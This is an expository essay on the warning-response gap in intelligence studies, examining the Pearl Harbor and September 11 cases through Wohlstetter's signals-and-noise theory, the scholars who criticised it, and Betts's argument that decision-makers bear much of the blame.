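# The Warning-Response Gap in Intelligence Studies, from Pearl Harbor to September 11

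## What the warning-response gap is

The warning-response gap is the failure of a warning to produce timely protective action when people who could have acted had received it or could have obtained it. The term belongs to intelligence studies, the academic field that examines how governments collect, interpret and use information about threats. Much of the field's thinking about the gap goes back to two attacks on the United States. Japan struck the naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, and the Islamist group al Qaeda carried out the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Before each attack, senior officials expected an attack of some kind, but the places that were hit were unprepared.

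By late November 1941, talks between the United States and Japan had broken down. The State Department delivered a last note on the 26th. The next day the Chief of Naval Operations told the commanders of the Pacific and Asiatic fleets to consider his despatch "a war warning" and to expect an aggressive Japanese move within a few days. The Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* recounts that he sent it before Washington had any intercepted messages showing how Tokyo had taken the note. The text, which survives as an exhibit of the Navy's Hart Inquiry, lists the targets he thought likely as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula to its south, and possibly Borneo. It does not mention Hawaii, where Japanese aircraft attacked the Pacific Fleet in harbour ten days later.

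In the summer of 2001 the warnings were more urgent but less specific. Late in June, intelligence officials circulated an advisory that "spectacular" attacks were highly probable in the near term. *The System Was Blinking Red* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, takes its title from a description of those weeks by George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence. In response to the warnings, American officials closed the embassy in Yemen, the Navy's Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and some 20 countries took part in operations against al Qaeda cells. Within the United States, however, the Commission concluded that "the domestic agencies never mobilized in response to the threat." On 11 September hijackers who had come from abroad flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

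### Warning, and two kinds of failure

A warning is a communication to someone able to act that a harm may be coming. An analyst's private suspicion is therefore not yet a warning, and neither is a memorandum to an office that can do nothing about it. Cynthia Grabo, who worked for 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, treats it as an axiom in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that what the analyst knows is useless until it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him, and that "he must know that he has been warned." He may not know, because intelligence services usually issue a series of reports and estimates of varying firmness rather than one clear and final alarm. Scholars and journalists add their own, and a busy reader may take in all of it without realizing that he is being asked to act.

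Strategic warning is notice that a kind of attack is likely, without its time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice specific enough about time, place or method to guide an immediate response. Usage varies, and Grabo distinguishes the two by timing. For her, tactical warning comes when the attack is under way or so close that the attacker can no longer call back his forces. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, and perhaps to prevent the conflict. The two definitions mostly agree, since detail tends to arrive late, but they give different results for the despatch of 27 November 1941. It left ten days to prepare, which makes it strategic by Grabo's definition, but it also gave a rough date and a short list of places, which for a commander in Manila was close to tactical warning.

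For studying the gap, a warning's content matters more than its timing, because the content determines what the recipient can do. A harbour commander who knows the day and direction of an attack can send out patrols. If he knows only that war is near, he has to choose between wearing out his crews on permanent alert and carrying on much as before. A general warning is still useful. Grabo points out that without strategic warning, nobody may tell intelligence collectors to look harder, and officials may then ignore or misread a tactical warning.

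An intelligence failure is an error in collecting, analysing or conveying information about a threat, while a policy failure is an error by decision-makers in using the information they had. Inquiries rely heavily on this distinction to assign blame, but political scientists have doubted that it is valid. Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, called intelligence failure "inseparable from policy failure," arguing that analysis and decision shape each other and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

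Grabo, writing from inside the profession, also does not blame only one side, and she describes a mechanism that supports Betts's view. If a government quietly puts its forces on alert without telling its analysts, the adversary may see the alert and ready his troops in response. The analysts, unaware of the alert, then report that the adversary is preparing to attack when his preparations are defensive. This would be classed as an intelligence failure, though the officials who didn't inform the analysts caused it. The two labels are therefore useful for describing where an error surfaced but are a poor guide to where it began.

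### From detection to action

A warning must pass through several steps before it protects anyone. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, uses a sequence that it credits to the strategist Thomas Mahnken: intelligence services collect information, analysts interpret it, and someone presents the interpretation to decision-makers, who then take the right action, the wrong action or none. Much of what went wrong in the best-known cases happened in the last step, so it helps to divide the sequence further, into seven links: detect, interpret, convey, believe, decide, assign and act.

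Suppose a dam above a town has developed a crack. One night the dam gives way and floods the town while everyone is still at home. Any one of the following would explain why nobody had left.

1. Detect: no inspector visited the dam that winter, so nobody saw the crack.
2. Interpret: an inspector saw it and took it for harmless settling.
3. Convey: the inspector understood the danger and wrote a report, which sat unread at the water company.
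4. Believe: the report reached the mayor, who remembered that the same inspector had raised an alarm two years earlier and that the dam had held.
5. Decide: the mayor believed the report but thought of the cost of emptying the town, and put the question off until after the weekend.
6. Assign: the mayor ordered an evacuation, and the police and the fire service each supposed that the other would knock on the doors.
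7. Act: the police had the job and set out to do it, with no buses and no list of the residents who could not walk.

The remedies for these seven cases have almost nothing in common, even though the cases look the same to the people in the flooded houses and much the same to the press. In all but the first, a reporter could truthfully write that someone had seen the crack beforehand. More inspections would have helped in the first case but made no difference in the last four, where the town already had the information it needed. An inquiry that works backwards from the disaster can easily stop at the first failure it finds, particularly if that failure suggests a reform that somebody already wanted.

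Errors in detecting, interpreting and conveying a warning are called intelligence failures, and errors in deciding, assigning and acting are called policy failures. Errors in belief can be either or both. When a mayor dismisses a report, the inspector may have written it badly or the mayor may have read it badly, and often both are true. Assigning is a separate link because a decision at the top of a government does not by itself give anyone lower down a task. Someone has to own the warning, with both the duty and the authority to see that people act on it. The Commission's account of 2001 focuses largely on the lack of such an owner inside the United States.

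Real cases are less orderly than the list. Influence also runs backwards along the chain. Grabo observes that a simple question from a senior official can set off more work than any amount of diligence by a junior analyst, so what leaders ask about affects what their services detect. Several links can fail at once. The chain can also hold in one place and break in another, as it did in 2001, when much the same reporting led to the emptying of a port in Bahrain but no change at security checkpoints in American airports. Because of such mixed results, Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting cases into warning successes and warning failures. She places outcomes on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. That seems right, and it means that whether "the warning" of 2001 failed is really several questions, with different answers for the embassy in Yemen and the airport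 in Boston.

### Where the term comes from

Scholars studied the problem for decades before it had this name. After the Second World War, researchers tried to explain why nations so often failed to respond adequately to signs of a coming attack, focusing on Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950. *The study of surprise attacks*, a review of that work, found many accounts of single cases and rather little theory. The most influential case study was Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which attributed the surprise to the difficulty of distinguishing signals, the pieces of information that pointed to the attack, from the noise of irrelevant and misleading ones. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) listed many victims that had ample warning, including the western European states in 1940, Stalin in 1941 and the parties to three Arab-Israeli wars.

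The term goes back to work on preventive diplomacy, the effort to keep disputes from turning violent. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a Carnegie Corporation of New York report, Alexander George and Jane Holl (1997) agreed with other specialists that prevention has no chance unless warning of a slowly developing crisis comes early, but argued that early warning is not enough. Leaders need warning that prompts them to act, and early warning is poorly suited to that because the signs are still ambiguous, the worst may never happen, and a leader who takes the signs seriously has to face difficult and unwelcome decisions that he could otherwise postpone. By the time the signs are plain, the easier ways of preventing the violence are usually gone.

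This moved the question somewhat away from the literature on surprise attack. A government that fears an attack on its own fleet has a strong motive to respond once it believes the warning. Preventive diplomacy mostly concerns violence against other people, so a government may fully believe the warning, and not be surprised by the violence, yet still do nothing. People who build early-warning systems for armed conflict still complain that decision-makers make too little use of their forecasts, even though the forecasts have improved a good deal. That is hard to explain if inaccuracy was the main problem.

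In 2010, Christoph Meyer and colleagues reviewed the debate over the "so-called warning-response-gap" in *Re-casting the Warning-Response-Problem*, which treats the gap as a problem of persuasion. Other writers have widened the range of events. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* argues against reserving the word "surprise" for military attacks. Its example is the fall of the Shah of Iran, in which the revolutionaries wanted to depose a ruler and the shock to Washington was a by-product. Grabo's list of what American leaders expect to be told about in advance already included invasions, the Iranian revolution and the oil crisis of 1973. The gap therefore requires only a harm, someone who foresaw it and someone else who could have acted, even if no enemy was trying to hide.

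### What makes a warning accurate

People often disagree about which warnings were accurate, which makes it hard to establish that a government ignored an accurate one. In July 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, predicted that terrorists would attack inside the United States. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* records that the estimate listed as vulnerable the White House, the Capitol, symbols of capitalism such as Wall Street, power grids, places where crowds gather, such as sports arenas, and civil aviation. The attacks six years later showed that the general forecast was correct. But the estimate did not give the date, the attackers' plan or the particular flights, and its list covered so much of American life that no one could have guarded all of it. It could justify a long programme, such as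 stronger cockpit doors, but it gave no basis for deciding what to do on a particular day.

The wording of warnings adds to the problem. Grabo cites studies in which "probably," "might" and "it is likely" conveyed quite different odds to different readers, even among people who had spent a long time discussing the same evidence. Attempts to fix the words to numbers, with "probable" standing for 60 to 90%, met resistance. Some statements are also worded so that no outcome could prove them wrong. In July 2001 the FBI told police forces that it had no information about a credible threat of attack in the United States but could not discount one, which would have held true whether or not an attack followed.

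A forecast can also match an event without having been about it. The threat reports of summer 2001 contained few specifics on time, place, method or target, and most suggested an attack overseas. The Commission, which had access to the files, would not say for certain that the reports related to the September plot, so calling them an accurate warning of 11 September goes further than its findings.

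Even good warnings go wrong most often on timing. Grabo lists many reasons why the signs may not become clearer as the day of an attack approaches: units and supplies arrive late, the weather turns, a mediator steps in, or the attacker's leaders hesitate. An analyst who correctly reports that an army is about to move may look mistaken a week later, when it has not. A warning can even change the outcome. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, noted that if an attacker cancels his plans because he has lost surprise, the prediction that stopped him will look false, so that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures." The famous cases therefore tend to be disasters, since a war that a timely alert prevented leaves little trace.

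The despatch of 27 November 1941 proved to be a good forecast. Japan went to war within days, and that December its forces attacked the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo. The commander at Pearl Harbor had received a correct warning of war, but it was, if anything, a reason to expect the attack somewhere else.

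## Pearl Harbor and the problem of signals among noise

By 1946 eight official inquiries had examined the attack on Pearl Harbor, mostly to decide who was to blame. The last, by a joint committee of Congress, produced 39 volumes of hearings. Roberta Wohlstetter used those volumes to study how a government that was reading Japan's secret messages could have failed to see the attack coming. She was a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military. One of her aims, according to History News Network, was to judge from the case whether the Soviet Union could carry out a surprise nuclear attack on the United States.

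In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) thought that the people involved had mostly read the evidence sensibly as it reached them, and she found this troubling. She accepted neither of the two explanations then in circulation: that the commanders in Hawaii had been criminally negligent, and that President Roosevelt had let the attack happen.

### Wohlstetter's argument

She begins with the noise, the mass of other material that arrived with the useful reports. Much of it was good intelligence about other things Japan might do. The US Army intelligence history *Uncertain Oracle* recounts that decoded messages pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia while coast watchers were reporting Japanese troops on their way to Manchuria. Both reports could be true, and an officer who took both seriously had two possible wars to consider before he thought about an attack on Hawaii.

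Each report also had several plausible readings. An analyst who read a consul's count of warships in a harbour could not tell from it whether the consul's government was planning to bomb the ships, wanted to know when they left, or simply collected such counts everywhere.

People who read intelligence have to choose which reports to take seriously, and their expectations influence the choice. By November 1941, American officials had strong and mounting evidence that Japan would move south. Reports that fit this expectation reinforced it, and officials could easily dismiss those that fit poorly as details. In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling called the danger a "poverty of expectations," or "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely."

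Secrecy and rivalry kept the reports apart, so few people could have checked one against another. The Army and the Navy ran separate intelligence services, and inside the Navy it was unclear whether the Office of Naval Intelligence or the operations staff was supposed to keep the fleet informed. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote to Washington in February 1941 asking the Navy to settle the question. Wohlstetter concluded that "no single person or agency ever had at any given moment all the signals."

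This leads to her point about hindsight, that the danger looks clear because the disaster has already happened. A historian who knows where the bombs fell can pull a dozen documents from the archive, read them together and wonder how anyone missed the pattern. The participants saw the same documents days apart, mixed with hundreds of others, and many never saw more than two or three.

Hindsight can distort memory in the other direction too. In *Critical Period* (1944), the Army Pearl Harbor Board compared what officials wrote before the attack with what they swore to afterwards. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, ranked air bombing first among the dangers to Pearl Harbor. In February General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, listed a surprise raid by air and submarine among the real perils there. After the attack, Knox remarked that nobody in Washington had expected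 it, and Marshall testified that, as far as he could recall, they had not anticipated an attack on Hawaii.

The Board found the contrast startling, but it is understandable, because planning for the worst case is different from expecting it that week. Still, the contrast limits what "poverty of expectations" can mean, since the air commanders in Hawaii had imagined the attack quite accurately. In March 1941, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger wrote an estimate that included a sudden air attack on the fleet with no prior warning from American intelligence. Eight months later, when reports that might have fitted the estimate began to arrive, hardly anyone used it to interpret them.

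### Too much information, or the wrong kind

The word "noise" covers two problems that are easily confused. One is overload, where a telling report has arrived but nobody reads it in time. The other is ambiguity, where the reports, however many there are, would look much the same whichever of the rival hypotheses was true.

A little probability makes the difference exact. Let H be the hypothesis that Japan will attack Pearl Harbor, and A the hypothesis that it will attack only in Southeast Asia. If a report E arrives, the odds of H against A change as follows:

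new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | A)

The fraction is the probability of seeing that report if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if A is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer starts with odds of 1 to 19, a 5% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor. Twenty reports that are equally likely under both hypotheses leave his odds at 1 to 19. One report that is ten times as likely under H as under A raises his odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%.

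More clerks and better filing would help an overloaded office, but not one whose reports are all about equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. That office needs a different source, such as a patrol plane in the right patch of ocean. A report can also be decisive on one question but worthless on another. A government's order to its embassies to burn their codes is strong evidence that war is coming, but it is little help in predicting where the first attack will come. Much of the intelligence Washington had in late 1941 was of this kind.

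### The decoded diplomatic traffic

American codebreakers solved Purple, Japan's main diplomatic cipher, in the summer of 1940, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The heads of Army and Navy intelligence and the State Department, along with a handful of other senior officials, could see the decoded messages, known as Magic, but the commanders in Hawaii could not. In 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, summarized the congressional findings in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor*, which records that the Army sent none of the material to its general in Hawaii because it did not trust its codes to protect the messages. The Navy occasionally sent Kimmel paraphrases of some of the material.

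The restriction was reasonable because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that the Americans were reading them. The Joint Committee accepted this, but thought the commanders should have received the substance of the decoded messages as estimates.

Magic gave its readers a close view of a failing negotiation. Tokyo set its envoys deadlines, and after 28 November its messages showed that it was continuing the talks only for appearance. A reader could fairly infer that war was near, but could not learn the war plan, because the messages were written for diplomats and mostly concerned diplomacy.

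In the first days of December, Tokyo ordered several of its missions to destroy codes and secret papers. Army and Navy experts later testified overwhelmingly that in the circumstances this meant war. Washington sent the news to Kimmel, who did not draw that conclusion. The naval messages evidently never reached Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, who was responsible for protecting the fleet in port. On the morning of the 7th, Washington read an instruction to the Japanese ambassador to deliver Tokyo's final note at one o'clock Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Marshall sent a new warning by commercial telegraph, but Short received it after the raid.

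### The request for ship positions

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Washington had a translation in October. In hindsight the request looks like a bombing grid, and many later writers have treated it as the clearest signal.

In October, Japanese agents were also reporting on naval installations at Seattle, Bremerton, Long Beach, San Diego, Panama and Manila. Admiral Theodore Wilkinson, the wartime head of naval intelligence, testified that the Japanese had a reputation as "meticulous seekers for every scrap of information." The request could have been routine intelligence gathering, a way to tell how quickly the fleet could put to sea, or preparation for sabotage.

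A second message made the innocent readings less plausible. On 15 November Tokyo, referring to the critical state of relations with the United States, asked for the reports at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra care for secrecy. Washington translated the message on 3 December, four days before the attack. No senior officer there attached much importance to either request, and nobody sent them to Hawaii.

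The Joint Committee declined to call the requests a bomb plot, but found that they showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and that the commanders should have had them. In the terms used above, the requests' ratio was above one, though by how much is hard to say. The Committee also learned from interrogations in Japan that officers there did not list the berthing reports among the information the attacking force had used. If that is right, the document that looks most like a target map was not very important to the people who chose the targets.

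### The warnings of late November

On 24 November Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, told Kimmel that Japan might make a surprise move "in any direction," including an attack on the Philippines or Guam. The "war warning" of 27 November listed targets in Southeast Asia and ordered Kimmel to carry out "a defensive deployment."

The Army sent its own warning that day. Radiogram No. 472, sent to Short over Marshall's name, said that negotiations were all but over and that hostile action was "possible at any moment." It directed him to undertake whatever reconnaissance and other measures he thought necessary, and to report what he had done. It also said that the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act, but that Short was not to let this policy jeopardize his defence. He was not to alarm the population or disclose intent, and he was to tell as few officers as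 possible. A heading in the Joint Committee's report refers to the "Do-Don't" character of the despatch. A few hours after the radiogram, a third message arrived from Army intelligence, saying that sabotage and espionage were probable and that hostilities might begin.

A commander could take all this as an order to prepare for an attack from outside, or as notice of a war that would start thousands of miles away, in which his own job was to avoid an incident and guard against local agents. Short took it the second way. Within an hour of receiving Marshall's radiogram, he ordered Alert No. 1, the lowest of his three levels, which covered only sabotage. Kimmel did not begin long-range air patrols around the island. As the Japanese fleet approached from the north, its radio operators plotted the American patrol planes by direction-finding and found them all to the southwest of Oahu.

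Short assumed the Navy was flying reconnaissance patrols, and Kimmel assumed the Army had alerted its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) explains that Short took the order to conduct reconnaissance for a mistake in wording, since the Navy had taken over that duty and he believed Marshall knew it. An official digest in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* faults both men for never discussing with each other what the warnings meant in the last ten days before the attack. Schelling's foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), includes contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the ingredients of surprise.

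Wohlstetter's account only partly fits this episode. Ambiguity explains why Short could misread the warnings, but not why two commanders on the same island, who both knew that their joint plans treated air attack as the chief danger, did not ask each other who was watching for one.

### The sabotage reply

Marshall had asked for a report of measures taken. Short replied, "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." His reply cited No. 472, so it was clearly an answer to Marshall's message. It did not mention reconnaissance, radar or air defence.

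Short's reply went to the right offices. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, wrote "Noted" on it with his initials. General Leonard Gerow, head of the War Plans Division, initialled his division's stamp. The copy also carries a rubber stamp, "Noted - Chief of Staff," without Marshall's initials. Marshall told the Army Board that he normally initialled everything. He pointed out that Short's reply was filed behind one from General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, which he had initialled. He said he did not remember Short's reply, but the presumption was that he had seen it.

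No one wrote back, and the Board found no record of any message to Short objecting to what he had done. Short naturally took the silence as approval. "I was a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it," he testified, adding that Washington had much more information than he did. Washington also went on sending him planes without ammunition, which he took as confirmation. He had other reasons for preferring the low alert, including a heavy air-training programme and ferrying bombers to the Philippines.

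Interpretation is again part of the explanation. *The Question of Sabotage*, a chapter of a declassified study of Magic, reports that everyone in Washington was looking out for sabotage. Some remembered the German sabotage of the First World War. The Navy's war warning also mentioned sabotage, in connection with Guam, Samoa and the continental United States. Short's reply looked sensible to someone expecting sabotage, and only with hindsight does it look like an answer to a different question. A generous reader might also have assumed that "liaison with Navy" covered the patrols.

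But the signals-and-noise account does not explain the rest. Short's reply was information about the American Army, which no enemy had disguised and which officers could interpret without guessing Japan's intentions. Even an officer who thought an attack on Hawaii most unlikely could have compared the order with the reply and seen that Marshall had directed reconnaissance and Short had reported none. He could also have compared Short's reply with those from the commanders in the Philippines, Panama and the West Coast, who had received similar warnings and all reported stronger measures. Marshall had written to Short twice in October to object to his use of airmen as guards against sabotage, so the issue was not new to Marshall's office.

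The War Department had thus moved from detecting the threat to deciding on a response and giving an order. It then received evidence that the order had not been carried out as intended, and it had more than a week to correct the problem. It could have done so with a two-line message, without any clearer knowledge of Japanese intentions.

Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* related, when the findings came out, that the Army Board criticized Marshall and Gerow for this. Stimson called the criticism of Marshall "entirely unjustified." Short, whom the Army had removed from command after the attack, testified to Congress in January 1946. Papers Past's *Made the Scapegoat*, a news report of the hearing, records his complaint that the War Department had had four years to admit it should have acted on his reply, and that Marshall had accepted responsibility only at that inquiry. The Joint Committee's *Investigation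 of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946) addressed the failure to follow up the reply under its own heading in the section on Washington's responsibilities. One of its general lessons was that supervisors "cannot safely take anything for granted in the alerting of subordinates."

### The last week and the last morning

Kimmel's radio intelligence unit could not read most Japanese naval messages, but it could identify ships by their call signs and locate them by direction-finding. On 1 December the Japanese fleet changed its call signs after only one month instead of the usual six. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer told him there was no reliable information on four aircraft carriers, whose signals nobody had picked up for more than two weeks.

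Carriers can fall silent because they are in port and don't need long-range radio, or because they are at sea and hiding. Kimmel accepted the estimate that they were in port, and he did not tell Short about the silent carriers. The Joint Committee severely criticized this omission and called the radio evidence among the most significant information on when, and to a degree where, Japan might attack.

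Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, reanalyzed the case with a model that updates the probabilities of different attacks as evidence comes in. They found that the silence carried considerable information. The probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low in their model, but they argue that it could still have been useful to decision-makers because the consequences were so large. This claim is weaker than the claim that Kimmel should have known, but more believable.

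On 6 December the FBI gave Army and Navy intelligence in Hawaii the transcript of a telephone call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan. The caller had asked about daily flights of large aircraft, searchlights and the number of ships in harbour. The two also talked about flowers, which the agents presumed to be a code. The Navy put the transcript aside for its linguists, and Kimmel did not see it until after the attack. An assistant intelligence officer took it to Short that evening, but Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious." The Joint Committee thought that the call pointed directly at Hawaii. It is the only item that a commander there received before the attack from someone who told him it was alarming.

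At about 6:45 the next morning the destroyer *Ward* attacked a submarine off the harbour entrance. Its report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12, and he notified his chief of staff, but nobody in the Navy told Short. The Navy had chased false submarine contacts before, so it was reasonable to want to check this one. However, the Navy had opened the submarine net across the channel before five o'clock to let in two minesweepers, and did not close it until 8:40.

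Shortly after seven, an Army radar crew that had kept its set running past its scheduled shutdown picked up a large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles out. The lieutenant on duty at the information centre knew that American bombers were due from California and told the crew not to worry about the formation, which dropped its first bombs at 7:55.

Both contacts could be explained innocently, which is Wohlstetter's point, and both came very late. Even if the lieutenant had understood at once what the radar showed, he would have had less than an hour. The Army's aircraft were on four hours' notice to fly and were parked close together in the open to guard them against saboteurs. An hour would have let gun crews reach their posts and ships close their watertight doors, which might have saved many lives, but few fighters would have got into the air. The value of the last signal depended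 on the alert that Short had chosen ten days earlier and that Washington had left in place.

More than 300 aircraft from six carriers took part in the attack. In under two hours, it inflicted 3,435 casualties on American forces and destroyed or badly damaged 188 of their planes and eight of their battleships. Japan lost 29 planes, five midget submarines and fewer than 100 men.

### Were the decisive signals ever there?

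Wohlstetter described Pearl Harbor as "an attack presaged by a mass and variety of signals." David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disputed this in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991). He argued that American intelligence never had a report that Japan was going to attack Pearl Harbor. Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the plan, so it could not appear in Magic; the striking force kept radio silence; and the Navy could read very little of the Japanese fleet's main operational code. In his view, the failure was therefore one of collection, and more skillful sorting of the available material could not have predicted the attack.

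Ariel Levite had reached a similar conclusion in his 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* by comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway, where six months later the Navy had good intelligence of a Japanese attack and acted on it. He inferred that scholars had put too much weight on the biases of the people receiving warnings and too little on the quality of the warnings. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, takes the same side in a 2013 book. According to Randy Burkett's review (2017), Dahl argues that nobody had collected intelligence specific enough for tactical warning before Pearl Harbor, so the problem was not picking signals out of noise.

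Richard Betts answered Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), objecting mainly to the comparison between Midway and Pearl Harbor. At Midway the United States and Japan were already at war, and no one had to be persuaded that Japan would attack Americans. Before Pearl Harbor the government was still negotiating, a visible mobilization might have provoked the war it was meant to guard against, and officials had to overcome their doubt that war would come at all. A difference in how leaders responded therefore can't be credited to the intelligence alone. Betts could also point to cases he had gathered earlier, such as Stalin in 1941, in which the victim had ample information and was surprised anyway, as evidence that better collection is not enough to prevent surprise.

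The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kahn and Levite have the stronger case on whether anyone could have predicted the attack. Apart from the general signs of war, the evidence pointing to Hawaii consists of the ship-position requests, the Mori call and the missing carriers. These would have made an attack there seem more likely to a careful reader, perhaps much more likely if he had all of them together, but hardly the most likely prospect. "A mass and variety of signals" fairly describes the evidence for war with Japan but overstates the evidence for an attack on Pearl Harbor.

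American listening posts had picked up some of the missing evidence, though. Several significant Magic messages were still untranslated when the attack came, because the services were short of linguists and slow to get intercepts from the field to Washington. In one of them, Tokyo asked for the first time about certain defences of the fleet in Pearl Harbor. The services were overloaded in the plain sense, and more money and staff could have eased the problem.

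The dispute over missing signals matters much less to the question of whether the defenders could have been ready. Short agreed before the Army Board that a commander should prepare for the worst the enemy could do, and his own plans identified the worst as an air attack. He had been warned that war could begin at any moment. The Joint Committee concluded that he and Kimmel had enough information to make a correct estimate, whatever else Washington might have sent them. The defenders did not need a decoded message naming Oahu to man the radar all day, though the committee's conclusion may seem harsh on two men whose superiors had a fuller picture and raised no objection. The missing signals explain why the attack was a surprise, but they explain much less about why the aircraft were on four hours' notice.

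### Who decides what counts as a signal

Wohlstetter says that analysts use their expectations to sort signals from noise, but she largely leaves open where those expectations come from. In *Constructing Cassandra*, Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn (2013) argue that they come from the culture and identity of the organization doing the sorting. Analysts work in a community with views about what counts as a serious source, which questions are worth asking and what sort of person is worth listening to. They treat a report that fits those views as a signal, and may never weigh one that does not.

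The book is about the CIA, which did not exist in 1941, and its cases are the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September. It blames traits such as a workforce drawn from too narrow a background, a fixation on secret sources, a demand for consensus and too much deference to policymakers.

Burkett, a member of the CIA's own history staff, objects that *Constructing Cassandra* sets aside the agency's successes and so never explains why the same culture didn't prevent them. He cites Mark Lowenthal, a former senior analyst, for the view that the workforce it describes is at best that of the 1960s. He adds that none of the book's Cassandras both clearly predicted what happened and could have changed the outcome. John McCone, the director who suspected that the Soviet Union would take a risk in Cuba in 1962, said that his judgment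 had little value until hard evidence came in. Burkett has an institution to defend, but his point about successes is strong, because a culture present in every case cannot explain why only some of them failed.

Still, something like their claim is visible in Hawaii. When Short's intelligence chief wondered whether an assistant was "too intelligence conscious," he was judging the man's habits rather than the Mori transcript. The Joint Committee evidently thought the armed services undervalued intelligence work, because it recommended choosing officers with an aptitude for it, keeping them in the job and protecting their promotion prospects. *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, A. R. Northridge's article for the CIA, examines how national stereotypes and wishful thinking colour an intelligence officer's views. Culture made some readings more comfortable than others, and seems to have determined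 who was listened to on the Saturday night before the attack. But it did not prevent officers from thinking of a carrier raid, since the same Army and Navy in Hawaii had produced the Martin-Bellinger estimate in March.

Wohlstetter's point about hindsight has held up best, and none of her critics really attacks it. Kahn's argument strengthens it by implying that some of the signals look telling only to a reader who knows the outcome. Wohlstetter's observation that the pieces were scattered also stands. Kimmel knew that the Navy had lost track of Japan's carriers, Short knew about the Mori call, Washington had the requests for ship positions, and no one had all three. Her account of how expectations filter evidence stands too, though it should be amended to allow that people can hold an expectation on paper and make no use of it. Her suggestion that the evidence for an attack on Hawaii was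 plentiful and merely buried is overstated.

The signal-and-noise theory does not cover the sabotage reply at all, but Wohlstetter's later work leaves room for it. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), she treated the problem of warning as inseparable from the problem of decision. On 28 November 1941 the War Department had already made its decision, and it had on file a signed reply from the general in Hawaii stating that he was guarding against sabotage instead.

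## Why leaders hear accurate warnings and do not act

Richard Betts, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, went further than Wohlstetter and attributed most of the problem to decision-making. He wrote in 1978, soon after Congress had investigated the intelligence agencies. Reformers had many plans for reorganizing them, but he doubted that this would do much good. The argument of his paper, *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, is less fatalistic than its subtitle sounds.

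### The argument of 1978

Betts starts from four premises:

1. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is ambiguous. There may be too little of it, or so much that parts of it conflict. An analyst who smooths over the conflict hides the uncertainty from his reader, while one who reports all of it leaves the reader to fall back on instinct.
2. Judgment is ambivalent. Analysts with mixed evidence write cautious assessments, and a leader can quote whichever half of a cautious assessment suits his policy.
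3. Reforms decay. New procedures cost time, effort and money, and people let them lapse unless they are of obvious use to those who read the intelligence.
4. Analysis and decision interact, so what leaders already believe affects what their services look for and which reports they take seriously.

Betts concludes that organizational changes cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, compares the history of reform to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a new weakness appears elsewhere after each repair. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky on the decay of reforms. Wilensky thought that time favours knowledge only in organizations devoted to scholarship, and that everywhere else departmental rivalries, established doctrine and the need to maintain authority win in the long run.

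The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 illustrates the fourth premise. American leaders were confident that he would stay in power. Kitchens recounts in *Crisis and Intelligence*, a 1984 talk that applies Betts's ideas, that nobody required analysts to consider whether religious and popular opposition might bring him down. According to one senior embassy official, American diplomats in Tehran had no direct meetings with religious leaders until March 1978. As a result, few reports on the opposition reached Washington, which gave leaders little reason to change their minds. A House subcommittee later blamed both the intelligence agencies and the policymakers, whose failures seem hard to separate.

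### Why Betts looks to the decision-makers

Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who read the analysis made most of the crucial mistakes. Analysts made them only occasionally, and the people who collected the information seldom did. In his 1982 book on surprise attacks, he again blamed political leaders, whose disbelief he considered the main cause.

Leaders fail to act partly because they have little time to read intelligence. Betts, who worked briefly as a junior staff member of the National Security Council, recalled that even he never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his job. A president has far more to read and less time for each subject. He reads summaries between other business, so he relies heavily on the assumptions he already holds to interpret them.

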